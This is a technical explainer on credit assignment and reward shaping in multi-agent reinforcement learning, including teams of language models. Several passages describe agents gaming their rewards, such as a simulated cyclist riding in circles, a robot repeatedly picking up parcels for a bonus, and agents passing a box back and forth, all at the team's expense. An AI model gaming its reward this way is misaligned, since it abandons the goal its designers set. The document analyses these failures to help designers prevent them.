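Wolpert and Tumer wanted each agent's reward to be easier to learn from than the team reward, without changing which actions are best. Let G be the team reward, aᵢ agent i's action, a₋ᵢ its teammates' actions and c a default action. The difference reward is

Dᵢ = G(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) − G(c, a₋ᵢ).

Suppose the agent compares two actions, a and a′, while its teammates' actions stay the same. The second term of Dᵢ is the same for both, so it cancels:

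Dᵢ(a) − Dᵢ(a′) = G(a, a₋ᵢ) − G(a′, a₋ᵢ).

Switching actions therefore changes the difference reward and the team reward by the same amount, so both rewards rank the agent's actions in the same way, whatever the default. Wolpert and Tumer call a reward with this property factored. *Improving Search Algorithms by Using Intelligent Coordinates* notes that subtracting any function of the teammates' actions from the team reward gives another factored reward. The one-shot game also keeps the same Nash equilibria, because the gain to an agent that switches actions alone is unchanged.

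The benefit is large in the 100-agent example. With 0 as the default, the contributions of the other 99 agents cancel, so each agent's reward equals its own contribution.

The teammates' contributions do not cancel completely in the warehouse game, because the effect of A's choice depends on B's choice. The table shows A's difference reward for each of the two possible defaults.

| A chooses | B chooses | Team reward | Default: Speed | Default: Space |
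|---|---|---|---|---|
| Space | Space | 18 | 9 | 0 |
| Speed | Space | 9 | 0 | −9 |
| Space | Speed | 9 | −1 | 0 |
| Speed | Speed | 10 | 0 | 1 |

If both firms choose at random, the difference reward is noisier than the team reward. The noise in A's comparison of its two actions depends on the sum of the reward's variances after each action. This sum is 20.25 + 0.25 = 20.5 for the team reward and 25 for the difference reward, whichever action is the default.

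A better choice is to subtract the team's average reward over A's possible actions, weighted by A's probability of choosing each one, with B's action held fixed. Wolpert and Tumer call this the aristocrat utility. If A chooses each action half the time, it receives 4.5 or −0.5 after Space and −4.5 or 0.5 after Speed, depending on B. The variances now add up to 12.5. However, the average depends on A's policy, so A's reward for the same pair of actions changes as A learns. The version with a fixed default, which Wolpert and Tumer call the Wonderful Life Utility, avoids this problem.

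A difference reward is the team reward minus what the team would have received if the agent had taken a default action instead. Researchers tested different defaults in a game in which each player chooses which nights of the week to visit a bar. If x players come on a given night, that night adds x·exp(−x/c) to the team reward, where c is the ideal attendance, so both empty and crowded nights add little. Players trained on the team reward did adequately in small groups, but their results got worse as the group grew. Players trained on difference rewards largely avoided this decline.

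The results still depended on the choice of default. When each player chose one night, using staying at home as the default gave quite good results, while using a hypothetical "average" attendance spread over all seven nights quickly led to the optimum. Attending every night was a poor default when players chose only a few nights, but it did as well as the average when they chose six. Of the three defaults, the average gives a reward closest to the aristocrat utility, which probably explains its success.

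### COMA's counterfactual baseline

To calculate a difference reward, a designer needs a default action and a way of finding out what the team would have earned with it. Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, introduced COMA, which learns the answer from experience. A central critic estimates the expected return Q(s, u) for a state s and joint action u. For agent i, with action uᵢ and history τᵢ, COMA calculates the advantage

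Aᵢ = Q(s, u) − Σ πᵢ(u′ | τᵢ) Q(s, (u₋ᵢ, u′)),

where the sum covers every action u′ that the agent could have taken. The subtracted part is the counterfactual baseline. It keeps the teammates' actions fixed and averages over the agent's own, as the aristocrat utility does. If B is on Space and A chooses each action half the time, the baseline is 13.5 and the advantages of Space and Speed are +4.5 and −4.5.

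Although the baseline depends on the agent's policy, it does not change the expected gradient. Call the baseline b. Its expected contribution is, apart from a minus sign,

Σ πᵢ(u′) ∇log πᵢ(u′) b = b Σ ∇πᵢ(u′) = b ∇1 = 0.

The first step uses the identity π∇log π = ∇π and the fact that b doesn't depend on which action the agent takes. The second step holds because the action probabilities always add up to 1, so their changes cancel. The baseline can therefore reduce the noise in the gradient without shifting its average. This also solves the aristocrat utility's problem of a reward that changes with the agent's own policy.

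The critic takes the teammates' actions as input and outputs a value for each of the agent's own actions. With five agents and ten actions each, it needs 10 outputs, whereas a critic with one output per joint action would need 100,000. It still has to learn accurate values, which Sunehag and colleagues argue is hard for a central critic without a simplifying structure such as their additive decomposition.

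Foerster and colleagues tested COMA on small battles in the video game StarCraft, where each agent controlled one unit and observed only its surroundings. All agents received the same reward, based on damage, kills and victory. The table shows average win rates for three methods. The first gives each agent a critic that uses only that agent's observations. The second uses a central critic with an ordinary baseline, which averages over the actions of the whole team.

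| Team | Local critics | Central critic, ordinary baseline | COMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 marines | 56% | 83% | 87% |
| 5 marines | 58% | 71% | 81% |
| 5 wraiths | 57% | 76% | 82% |
| 2 dragoons and 3 zealots | 19% | 39% | 47% |

The central critic accounted for most of the improvement, and the counterfactual baseline added 4 to 10 points. In the mixed team, even COMA did worse than a hand-written rule, which won 63% of the battles by having every unit attack the same enemy.

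### Shapley values

Difference rewards do not divide the team's result among the agents. At Space–Space, with Speed as the default, each firm's difference reward is 9. The two rewards total 18, more than the 8 by which the firms' choices raised the team reward (from 10 to 18), because each firm gets credit for the whole benefit of matching.

The Shapley value, the average over joining orders that Triantafyllou and colleagues use to assign blame, avoids this double counting. If v(S) is what the team earns when only the agents in S take part, agent i receives

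φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where the sum covers every group S that does not contain i. At Space–Space, suppose a firm that does not take part chooses Speed. If A joins first, it changes the reward from 10 to 9, and if it joins after B, from 9 to 18. Its share is the average of −1 and 9, which is 4. B also gets 4, and the shares add up to 8.

Calculating an agent's Shapley credit exactly requires the value of every possible group of agents, which means 1,024 groups for 10 agents and more than a million for 20. Wang and colleagues reduce the computation by training a network to estimate an agent's contribution to a group directly, then averaging the estimates over a sample of groups.

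A fair share of the team's reward is not always a good training signal. In the climbing game, suppose the agents are at the equilibrium (a1, b1), worth 7, and their default actions are a2 and b2. Changing A's action from a2 to a1 changes the reward from 5 to 0 if B plays b2, and from 6 to 7 if B plays b1. A's Shapley share is therefore (−5 + 1)/2 = −2. Switching to a2 would raise A's share to 0 but lower the team's reward from 7 to 6. A difference reward would not encourage this switch, because it is calculated using only B's actual action, b1.

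It is not obvious what a team of language models would do without one of its members. *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (Yang, Mallick and colleagues, 2025) proposes replaying the original conversation up to the missing agent's first message, then letting the other agents continue with a fixed baseline, such as a frozen model, in its place. A judge would then divide each agent's share among its messages. The paper does not test the proposal in experiments.

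*Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) introduces SHARP, a training method for teams in which a planner assigns subtasks to workers. SHARP is named after the Shapley value but uses an approximation that takes less compute. It removes one worker from the finished run and records how much the final score changes. The worker's credit is therefore closer to a difference reward, with the worker's absence as the default, than to a Shapley value. The planner's credit depends on the average of its workers' positive credits. Each agent also receives the shared reward and a reward for valid tool calls.

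With an 8-billion-parameter model, SHARP averaged 32.56 on four benchmarks, compared with 30.81 for MATPO, a similar method that gives every agent the shared reward. On MuSiQue, which tests questions that require several steps, SHARP scored 50.76 and MATPO scored 47.00. Giving individual credit only to the planner raised the score to 47.60, and giving it only to the workers raised it to 48.00, so most of the gain came from giving it to both. The share of worker calls that harmed the result, as measured by SHARP's own credit, fell from 5.48% to 4.40%.

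### Estimating credit by regression

COSAC takes the idea of solving equations for each agent's contribution and applies it to teams whose agents act in sequence. From one batch of episodes, it fits a model in which the team reward is a sum of separate contributions. It then uses later agents' current policies to sample their likely responses to each alternative action. An agent's credit combines its own estimated contribution with the change it causes in later agents' contributions. COSAC updates agents in the order they act, so later agents still have the policies that produced the batch and it needs no importance weights.

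Deshmukh and colleagues first tested this in an artificial task where they could calculate the correct credit. With 16 agents, the mean squared error of COSAC's credit was about 30 times smaller than MA-GRPO's, which gives every agent the same shared signal. Better credit helped learning mainly in larger teams. The table shows normalised regret, which measures how far a method's rewards fell short during training, so lower is better. HA-GRPO uses importance weights.

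| Method | 2 agents | 4 agents | 10 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared signal (MA-GRPO) | 0.116 | 0.116 | 0.125 |
| Importance weights (HA-GRPO) | 0.119 | 0.142 | 0.253 |
| COSAC | 0.125 | 0.115 | 0.102 |

They then trained teams of four small language models on ten science questions. Each model saw the earlier models' reasoning before answering. When the reward depended on the team agreeing on the correct answer, COSAC reached a final reward of 0.910, compared with 0.838 for MA-GRPO. The standard errors were 0.039 and 0.043, and there were only ten questions, so the difference could be partly due to chance. When the reward depended on each model's own answer being correct, MA-GRPO scored slightly higher, at 0.922 compared with 0.903.

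In a programming test, COSAC learned faster on average, but one of the ten tasks accounted for 81% of the gain. The two methods reached the same final reward in 22 of 30 runs. The evidence for using individual credit in small teams of language models is therefore weaker than it might appear from the artificial task.

Estimating each agent's contribution poorly can work worse than using the shared reward directly. In one game, two agents received a shared reward of 1 if their choices were both odd or both even, and −1 otherwise. This reward can't be written as a sum of separate contributions from each agent. COSAC, which usually assumes such a sum, had a regret of 0.144, compared with 0.104 for the shared reward. Adding a term for every pair of actions reduced COSAC's regret to 0.084, but the number of these terms grows quickly with the size of the team.

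### Running the alternative

Teams of language models have an advantage over robots because they can often go back to an earlier point and try something else. *The Trace Is the State* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses this in a method called C3, which returns to the point where an agent wrote a message, substitutes another message, and lets the later agents finish. The credit for a message is the average reward after it minus the average reward after the alternatives.

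If the log contains everything that affects what happens next, restarting from it has the same effect as restoring the true state. Chen and colleagues write this condition with do(a) because replacing the message is an intervention. They prove that the resulting credit is unbiased under the policies the agents had during the run. The guarantee fails if something outside the log affects what happens next, such as a website that has changed since the run.

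SHARP removes an agent's message, so the later agents read a text with a gap, which might never occur in a normal run. This changes the credit of every alternative message at that point by the same amount, so it does not affect their ranking, but it can distort comparisons between agents.

Chen and colleagues tested C3 on a team of two models solving maths problems. They compared its ranking of alternative messages with a reference ranking based on 16 fresh continuations of each message. With only four continuations, C3's rank correlation with the reference was 0.69, close to the 0.73 between two such references. A learned critic's correlation was 0.29. Teams trained with C3 solved 82.8% of MATH500 problems, compared with 74.5% for teams trained with the same score for every message and 69.3% for teams trained with a central critic. On GSM8K, an easier set of problems, teams trained with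 C3 and teams trained with the shared score both solved 93.4%.

Accurate credit does not guarantee a useful signal. Chen and colleagues split the continuations of each first message into two halves and checked whether both halves ranked the alternative messages the same way. The rank correlation was 0.64 in the two-agent team but only 0.01 in a chain of ten. The noise roughly doubled, but the main reason was that the variance in the messages' true values fell from 0.077 to 0.003. In the longer chain, the first agent's choice of message hardly affected the final result, so any method would have had little to detect.

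The extra runs also use up reward evaluations. When Deshmukh and colleagues gave each method the same number of evaluations in their artificial task, C3 had a regret of 0.273 with ten agents, compared with 0.102 for COSAC, because testing alternatives left C3 with fewer policy updates.

### Accurate credit at Speed–Speed

Suppose both warehouse firms have settled on Speed, and A considers Space. With Speed as the default, A's difference reward for Space is 9 − 10 = −1. A's Shapley share is also −1, because B is on its default action and adds nothing. If A still tries Space 1% of the time, COMA's baseline is 9.99 and the advantage of Space is −0.99. Running the alternative, as C3 does, also gives −1. Yet steering A to Space would raise the team's reward to 18 once B adapted.

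These methods all correctly measure the post-policy effect. But as long as B's policy is to choose Speed whatever A does, rerunning that policy any number of times will not show what B could learn to do.

More accurate credit can make the better equilibrium harder to reach. B does better with Space only if A chooses it more than 10% of the time. Each accurate estimate of −1 gives A a reason to choose Space less often. An agent with noisier estimates might occasionally keep trying Space long enough for B to start choosing it too.

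## Which individual shaping rewards conflict with the team's objective?

At Speed–Speed, accurate credit discourages firm A from trying Space, so a designer may want to add a reward that encourages A to try it. A difference reward ranks A's actions in the same order as the team reward, but an arbitrary bonus may not. Some shaping rewards never change which policy is best, while others can raise an agent's reward as the team's result gets worse.

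### Shaping rewards that cancel out

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, described a shaping reward that is safe for a single agent in any task. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which usually reflects how promising the state is. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

on top of the task reward, where γ is the discount factor. Over an episode of T steps, the discounted shaping rewards add up to

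Σₜ γᵗ [ γΦ(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ) ] = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

The potential of every state in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. If the final state has a potential of zero, only −Φ(s₀) remains. The agent can't influence where it starts, so the shaping reward changes the return of every policy by the same amount, and the best policy stays the best. (If episodes never end, a γ below 1 shrinks the last term to zero.)

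Suppose γ = 1 and the agent passes through states with potentials 2, 5, 9 and 0. Its shaping rewards are +3, +4 and −9, which total −2. On a shorter route through potentials 2, 1 and 0, the shaping rewards are −1 and −1, which also total −2.

The shaping reward can still speed up learning, because the agent gets feedback before it reaches the goal. Klassen (2016) notes in the slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* that the ideal potential of a state is the highest return the agent can expect from it. The designer rarely knows this number but can often estimate it. In one test, an agent crossed a grid and received a reward of −1 for each step. Each move went in the intended direction 80% of the time and in a random direction otherwise. The potential was minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8, which is roughly the expected total reward for the remaining steps.

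Ng and colleagues also proved that any added reward without this form can make a worse policy look best in some task. Such a reward may still be harmless in a particular task, but the designer has to know something about that task to be sure.

The warehouse game ends after one round, so a potential-based reward would give A the same amount, −Φ(s₀), whatever it chose. A bonus for choosing Speed is therefore not potential-based, and neither is the bonus for Space that removed the Speed–Speed equilibrium.

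### The same equilibria, but a different destination

*Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems* (Devlin and Kudenko, 2011) extended the result to several agents. If the teammates' policies are fixed, a potential-based reward shifts agent i's return by the same amount for each of its policies, so its best reply stays the same. In a Nash equilibrium every agent plays a best reply, so the set of equilibria doesn't change, no matter how many agents receive such a reward.

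If the task reward is shared, any gain in an agent's shaped return equals the gain in the team objective. The agent's total training reward over an episode therefore still reflects its effect on the team exactly, although its reward for a single step may not.

The theorem does not determine which equilibrium the agents will reach. Devlin and Kudenko tested this with a game in which the first agent chooses between a safe option worth 9 and a state where the reward is 10 if both agents pick the same action and −10 if they don't. Ordinary Q-learners reached the best outcome in 72% of cases, and agents with potentials that increased on the way to a match reached it every time. When the potentials increased on the way to a mismatch, the agents never reached the best outcome and settled for the safe 9. Mismatching is not an equilibrium with or without the shaping, so they did not learn to mismatch.

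Shaping changes what the agents try first. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a Q-learner shaped by a fixed potential makes the same updates as an unshaped one that starts with the potentials as its value estimates. For a single agent under the usual learning conditions, a bad starting estimate only delays learning the best policy. In a team, it can lead one agent to explore differently, which changes what its teammates experience and may lead the whole team to a worse equilibrium.

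### Potentials that change during training

Designers may want to update the potentials as they learn more about the task. Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, showed that the equilibria stay the same if the shaping reward is

F(s, t, s′, t′) = γΦ(s′, t′) − Φ(s, t),

where t and t′ are the times at which the agent entered the two states. The terms cancel as before, provided the algorithm later subtracts the same potential that it added. If it adds 10 when the agent enters a state but recalculates the potential as 4 before the agent leaves, the agent keeps the other 6 (ignoring discounting).

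An extreme test used a version of the matching game where the safe option was worth 5. Each agent drew a new random potential every time it entered a state, usually between 0 and 50, so the shaping rewards were often larger than the task rewards. The agents still settled only on the safe option or a match, even when the researchers biased the potentials towards the mismatch. They also found the best outcome more often than agents without shaping, which found it less than 10% of the time.

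Modern training methods can break the conditions for this guarantee, for example by replaying old data or rescaling rewards. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) also lists as an open question how the stability of learning is affected by how fast shaping rewards change.

### A separate potential for each agent

*MARS-RA* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses changing potentials to give each robot its own feedback. A model that can interpret images compares the robots' camera views in pairs and judges which robot is contributing more. A statistical method turns these judgements into a score for each robot, which serves as its potential. The potential is zero at the end of the episode, as the proof requires.

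The researchers tested the method on three simulated tasks. The final success rates were 52% for two robots passing through a doorway, 68% for three robots herding sheep and 46% for four robots collecting balls. Robots trained with the same learning algorithm but without shaping cooperated only to a limited extent. When the model scored each robot directly instead of comparing pairs, the teams' success rates fluctuated widely and were lower overall. Both versions used potentials, so the difference came from the quality of the potentials.

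*Automata-Conditioned Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Yalcinkaya, Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues, 2026) gives each agent a simpler potential, which is 1 once the agent has finished its own task and 0 before that. A task might be to reach one marked square and then another, and some doors open only while an agent stands on a button. The team earns 1 if every agent finishes its task and 0 otherwise. In four layouts, two with two agents and two with four agents, every version trained without this shaping got stuck in poor solutions. With shaping and a pretrained representation of the tasks, teams succeeded in 82% of episodes in one two-agent layout and 74% in one four-agent layout.

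However, the formula in the paper does not reset the potential to zero when an episode ends. If γ is close to 1 and time runs out, an agent that has finished its task keeps a reward of about 1 even if the team has failed. Suppose an agent has two options. It can finish its own task for certain, which gives the team a 50% chance of success, or it can hold a door open first, which raises the team's chance to 60% but lowers the agent's own chance of finishing to 70%. The agent's expected reward is about 1.5 for the first option and 1.3 for the second, although the second is better for the team. Resetting the potential would change these expected rewards to 0.5 and 0.6, the same as the team's.

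In *Shaping Advice in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Xiao, Ramasubramanian and Poovendran, 2022), each agent's potential depends on every agent's action as well as the state. The shaping shifts the values of different actions by different amounts, so an agent that picks the action with the highest shaped value may choose wrongly. In the version that looks one step ahead, the agent has to add the potential back before comparing its actions.

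Some rewards that researchers describe as potential-based do not cancel. In *TAR2*, Kapoor, Tessera and colleagues (2025) divide a team's final reward among agents and time steps, and add each agent's portion to the reward it already receives. They state that this preserves the best policies. But if the team's final reward is G and an agent's portions total wG, the agent receives G(1 + w) before discounting. A policy with G = 10 and w = 0.2 earns the agent 12, while one with G = 9 and w = 0.5 earns it 13.5, so the agent would prefer the policy that is worse for the team. If w were the same for every policy, the agent would rank policies as the team does, but the method is meant to give an agent a larger share when it contributes more.

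### A bonus that is too large

Suppose both warehouse firms receive the team sum, and A also receives a bonus b whenever it chooses Speed. If B chooses Space, A gets 18 from Space and 9 + b from Speed. If b is above 9, A does better with Speed whatever B does. B's best reply to Speed is Speed, so the only equilibrium is Speed–Speed, and the team's result falls from 18 to 10.

When b is below 9, Space–Space is still an equilibrium, but it is harder to reach. As before, q is the probability A assigns to B choosing Space. Without a bonus, A prefers Space when q is above 0.1. The bonus adds b to A's expected payoff from Speed, which raises this threshold to (1 + b)/10. B receives no bonus, so its threshold stays at 0.1. The last column of the table shows how often both firms choose Space in the first round if each firm's initial belief is a random number between 0 and 1.

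| Bonus for Speed | A chooses Space if q is above | Both choose Space at first |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 81% |
| 2 | 0.3 | 63% |
| 5 | 0.6 | 36% |
| 8 | 0.9 | 9% |

A's reward now understates the benefit of choosing Space. If B is on Space, A's move from Speed to Space adds 9 to the team's reward but only 9 − b to A's own, where b is the bonus. A still gains 4 if the bonus is 5, but it loses 1 if the bonus is 10, even though the team still gains 9.

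More generally, suppose an agent's bonuses can add between 0 and M to its return. The agent will give up at most M points of team reward to collect these bonuses, as long as its teammates keep their policies. If the teammates adapt, the team may lose more than M.

Devlin and Kudenko also tried a bonus large enough to change the equilibria of their matching game. Agents received 10 for entering the state where they had to match and another 30 if they failed to match. After the penalty of 10, a mismatch was worth 30 in total, compared with 20 for a match and 9 for the safe option. The agents learned to mismatch. If the 30 had been a potential, they would have lost it on leaving the mismatch state.

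### A bonus that the agent can collect repeatedly

Even a small bonus can outweigh the task if the agent can earn it many times. In an example from Klassen, an agent loses 1 for each step and earns 100 at the goal, and the designer adds a bonus of 3 for each step towards the goal. The agent now gains 2 for a step forward and loses 1 for a step back, so it gains 1 each time it goes forward and back. With unlimited time, it can earn more by doing this forever than by reaching the goal. Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm ran into this problem in 1998 when they trained a simulated cyclist with rewards for riding towards a goal but no penalty for riding away. The cyclist rode in circles around the starting point.

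A private bonus can conflict with the team's objective. Suppose a robot earns the team 10 points for each parcel it delivers, and a delivery takes ten steps. The designer also gives the robot a private bonus of 3 for picking up a parcel. In ten steps, the robot can make one delivery and earn 13, or pick up a parcel and put it down again five times and earn 15. It will therefore stop delivering, even though the bonus is less than a third of what a delivery is worth, and the team will lose 50 points over 50 steps.

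A potential solves this. If holding a parcel has a potential of 3 and γ = 1, the robot gains 3 when it picks one up and loses 3 when it puts it down or delivers it. Ten steps of picking up and putting down earn nothing, while a delivery earns 10. Xiao and colleagues use potentials because, without discounting, the shaping rewards sum to zero around any closed loop.

Two agents can also create a loop together. If A earns a bonus for each box it puts on a shelf and B earns one for each box it takes off, both can keep earning by moving the same box. Such a loop is hard to notice by checking each agent's bonus separately.

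If a robot gets a bonus each time it picks up a parcel, the first bonus may reflect progress towards a delivery. Picking up the same parcel again earns the same bonus but does nothing for the team, so the robot's reward no longer tracks its effect on the team.

### A bonus that agents compete for

Suppose two agents can each rush to pick up an item or wait. Both agents receive the team reward, which is 10 for picking up the item. If both rush, they collide, and the team reward drops by 1. The agent that picks up the item also receives a bonus b, and if both rush, each has an equal chance of getting it.

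If its teammate rushes, an agent gets 10 by waiting and expects 9 + b/2 by rushing, so rushing is better for the agent when b is above 2. If its teammate waits, rushing is always better, because otherwise nobody picks up the item. So when b is above 2, both agents rush and the team gets 9 instead of 10. The table shows the agents' expected rewards when b is 4.

| A | B | Team reward | A's expected reward | B's expected reward |
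|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rush | Rush | 9 | 11 | 11 |
| Rush | Wait | 10 | 14 | 10 |
| Wait | Rush | 10 | 10 | 14 |
| Wait | Wait | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The agents would do better by taking turns, because each would then average 12. But whichever agent is due to wait can gain 1 by rushing, because rushing lowers the team's reward by 1 but moves an expected 2 points of bonus from its teammate to itself.

The loss can grow with the size of the team. Suppose each additional agent that rushes reduces the team's reward by another 1 point, and the bonus is 5.5. A fifth agent still gains by joining, because its expected share of the bonus is 1.1. A sixth would expect only about 0.92, so it stays out. With five agents rushing, the team gets 6.

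The conflict disappears if the agents split the bonus equally regardless of who picks up the item. When one agent rushes, the other then gets the same share by waiting and avoids the collision. A difference reward with waiting as the default would also work, since it gives −1 to an agent that rushes when its teammate is also rushing.

### A bonus for one agent only

A bonus can also change the behaviour of teammates who don't receive it. Suppose A gets a bonus of 5 for Speed, B starts by choosing at random, and A settles on a choice before B does. Without the bonus, A would expect 13.5 from Space and 9.5 from Speed, so it would choose Space. B would learn to do the same, and the team would get 18. With the bonus, A expects 14.5 from Speed and chooses it instead. B learns to match A, and the team gets 10.

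The bonus is well below 9, so Space–Space is still an equilibrium, but the firms no longer reach it. Removing the bonus after training does not fix this, because Speed–Speed is also an equilibrium without it.

B's reward was always the team's reward, and its responses to A always improved the team's result. The error came from A's reward, which rose by 1 point when A chose Speed but did not reflect the team's loss. That loss was 4 points at first (13.5 versus 9.5) and 8 points once B had adapted (18 versus 10).

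Teammates' responses can also make a private bonus useful, as with the bonus for Space. Devlin and Kudenko cite an experiment in *Social Reward Shaping in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, by Babes, Munoz de Cote and Littman, in which an agent with shaping rewards led an agent without them to a joint policy with a higher average reward. To predict the effect of giving one agent a bonus, a designer has to consider how the others will respond, even if their rewards stay the same.

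### A test for designers

A designer can check a shaping reward by testing whether every policy change that raises an agent's own return also raises the team's. This is close to the property Wolpert and Tumer call factored. The designer freezes the teammates' policies, tries several policies for the agent, and records the task reward separately from the agent's total reward. The comparison has to cover whole episodes, because a potential-based reward may look misleading at a single step even though it cancels out by the end.

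The result can depend on the teammates' policies. The table shows what happens when A switches from Space to Speed with a bonus of 5 for Speed.

| Probability that B chooses Space | Change in A's reward | Change in the team's reward | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +6 | +1 | Pass |
| 0.3 | +3 | −2 | Fail |
| 0.5 | +1 | −4 | Fail |
| 0.8 | −2 | −7 | Pass |
| 1 | −4 | −9 | Pass |

A designer who tested only the cases where B always makes the same choice would miss the conflict. It occurs when B's probability of choosing Space is between 0.1 and 0.6, which is likely early in training, when agents explore at random. Any positive bonus for Speed creates a conflict over some range of probabilities, but a smaller bonus narrows that range. With a bonus of 0.1, the range is only 0.1 to 0.11, and a designer might accept that risk in return for faster learning.

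The designer should then repeat the test after letting the teammates relearn. Suppose the firms are at Space–Space and the bonus for Speed is 8.5. If B keeps its policy, A loses 0.5 by switching to Speed and the team loses 9, so both rewards fall and the bonus passes the test. But if B adapts, A ends up with 18.5 instead of 18, while the team's reward falls from 18 to 10. An agent that plans far enough ahead to expect B's response would leave the team's best equilibrium, even though switching lowers its own reward at first.

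## Do partly individual rewards help or harm teams in practice?

Individual rewards often help a team learn faster, but permanently adding them to the team reward can lower the team's final performance. In experiments, this risk has been smaller when designers reduced the individual rewards during training or adjusted them according to the team's performance. Where agents' interests partly conflict, permanently basing a small part of each agent's reward on its own results has sometimes worked better than sharing all rewards.

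The researchers below mostly scored teams on the task itself, by counting goals, wins, deliveries or apples, and did not count the bonuses that helped the agents learn.

### When the team reward is rare

A football team that gets a reward only for goals may play for a long time without learning anything. Rewards for good passes and shots give the players more feedback, but the players may pursue these rewards even when doing so leads to fewer goals. *Individual Reward Assisted Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) presents IRAT, a method that aims to avoid this by training two policies for each agent. The individual policy learns from the agent's own frequent rewards, and the team policy learns from the rare team reward. During training, the agents act using only their individual policies, and the team policies learn from the same games, with importance weights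 to correct for the difference between the policies. After training, the agents use only their team policies.

IRAT passes knowledge between the individual and team policies by penalising differences between them. Early in training, the main penalty applies to the team policy, which therefore copies basic skills from the individual policy. As training continues, this penalty shrinks and a penalty on the individual policy grows, so the individual policy moves towards the team policy and plays more games that earn team rewards.

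Wang and colleagues tested IRAT with useful, misleading and conflicting individual rewards, and scored every method by the team reward. In the useful case, five predators chased two faster prey. A predator earned 5 for touching prey, but the team earned 20 only if at least two predators touched the same prey. Agents trained on the team reward alone learned almost nothing. Training on individual rewards alone produced a fairly good team and worked better than training on the sum of the two rewards, but IRAT did best.

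In the misleading case, four agents had to find two landmarks, and finding one required at least two agents to reach it together. Each agent lost points for its distance to the nearest landmark that the team hadn't found. Finding a landmark could suddenly lower an agent's own reward, because the penalty switched to the other landmark. The other methods found one landmark at best, for a team reward of 10 per episode. IRAT earned a higher team reward, even though its agents' individual rewards fell late in training.

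In the conflicting case, three agents had to reach a landmark at the same time, but the landmark was smaller than any of them, so they were bound to collide, which their individual rewards penalised. IRAT earned much more team reward than the other methods, but less individual reward than agents that trained on individual rewards alone.

The football test shows the effect on learning speed more clearly. Four players attacked a goal defended by a rule-based team. The team reward was 1 for each goal, while the individual rewards covered positioning, shooting, passing and possession. With IRAT, the team averaged six goals a game within 5 million training steps, while the other methods needed at least 20 million. Players that trained only on goals eventually scored as many as IRAT's, so the individual rewards sped up learning without raising the best result. Players that trained only on individual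 rewards improved quickly, but began to score fewer goals after about 15 million steps, as they found better ways to collect their own rewards. Adding the individual rewards to the team reward also gave a fast start but a lower final score.

Switching abruptly from individual to team rewards had mixed results. In football, the players' scores rose after the switch. In the predator task, the agents gradually forgot their skills because they earned the team reward too rarely to maintain them.

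### Moving gradually to a shared reward

OpenAI (2018) used a smoother transition for OpenAI Five, a team of five neural networks that played the video game Dota 2. A setting called team spirit, written τ, controlled how much the players shared. If player i earns ρᵢ and the team's average is ρ̄, the player receives

rᵢ = (1 − τ)ρᵢ + τρ̄.

Suppose one of five players earns 10 and the others earn nothing. With τ = 0, that player keeps all 10. With τ = 0.3, it receives 7.6 and each teammate receives 0.6. With τ = 1, each player receives 2. The total is 10 in each case, so team spirit changes only each player's share.

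OpenAI raised τ from 0 to 1 over the course of training. The developers wanted the players to end up optimizing the whole team's reward, but found that a lower τ early on gave each player clearer feedback about its own skills. In a later run, they raised τ from 0.3 to only 0.8, and the resulting team won more than 98% of its games against the version that had beaten the world champions in April 2019. A team can therefore become strong without full sharing, but it's unclear how much the schedule helped because the developers also changed other settings during training.

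Even with full sharing (τ = 1), the players' rewards still came mostly from shaping rewards based on statistics such as wealth, kills and deaths. Sharing these rewards stops teammates from competing for kills, but the whole team could still value kills too highly. When OpenAI removed the shaping rewards and rewarded a one-against-one player only for winning or losing, training was about ten times slower and the player reached a skill rating of 70 instead of 90.

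Such a schedule can help in the variant of the warehouse game where a firm alone on Speed earns 12, because raising τ there changes what the firms do. The table leaves out equilibria in which the firms randomise.

| Team spirit (τ) | Equilibrium | Team sum |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.44 | Both on Speed | 10 |
| 0.44 to 0.67 | One on Space, one on Speed | 15 |
| Above 0.67 | Both on Space | 18 |

In this variant, a designer who stopped at τ = 0.5 would lose 3 points compared with full sharing. In the original game, starting with a low τ can do lasting harm. With random initial beliefs, both firms choose Space in the first round 48% of the time at τ = 0.3, compared with 81% under full sharing. If they settle on Speed–Speed while τ is low, they can stay there after τ reaches 1, so fading out individual rewards may not undo what the agents have learned.

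### Letting match results set the weights

A designer can also let the team's results determine how much each individual reward counts. *Emergent Coordination Through Competition* (Liu, Lever and colleagues, 2019) did this with 32 players in simulated two-against-two soccer. Each player had its own weights for scoring, conceding, running towards the ball and moving the ball towards the opponents' goal. If a player's expected win rate against another player fell below 47%, it could inherit that player's network and reward weights, with small random changes. Weights that helped players win therefore spread through the population.

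The players first learned to chase the ball and crowd around it. The weight on running towards the ball then fell, and teammates spread out and made more long passes. The researchers also staged a situation in which a player with the ball faced two opponents and had a free teammate on one side. In 100 trials for each side, an early version of the players completed 0 passes on one side and 31 on the other, and a later version completed 76 and 56.

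Liu, Lever and colleagues scored the players by goal difference against three fixed teams. Adding the individual rewards helped players start winning much earlier in training. However, every version with these rewards also let their weights evolve, so the experiment doesn't show how well fixed weights would have worked. The change in the players' behaviour fits the falling weight on ball-chasing, but the extra practice they had by then could also explain it.

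### Learning the rewards themselves

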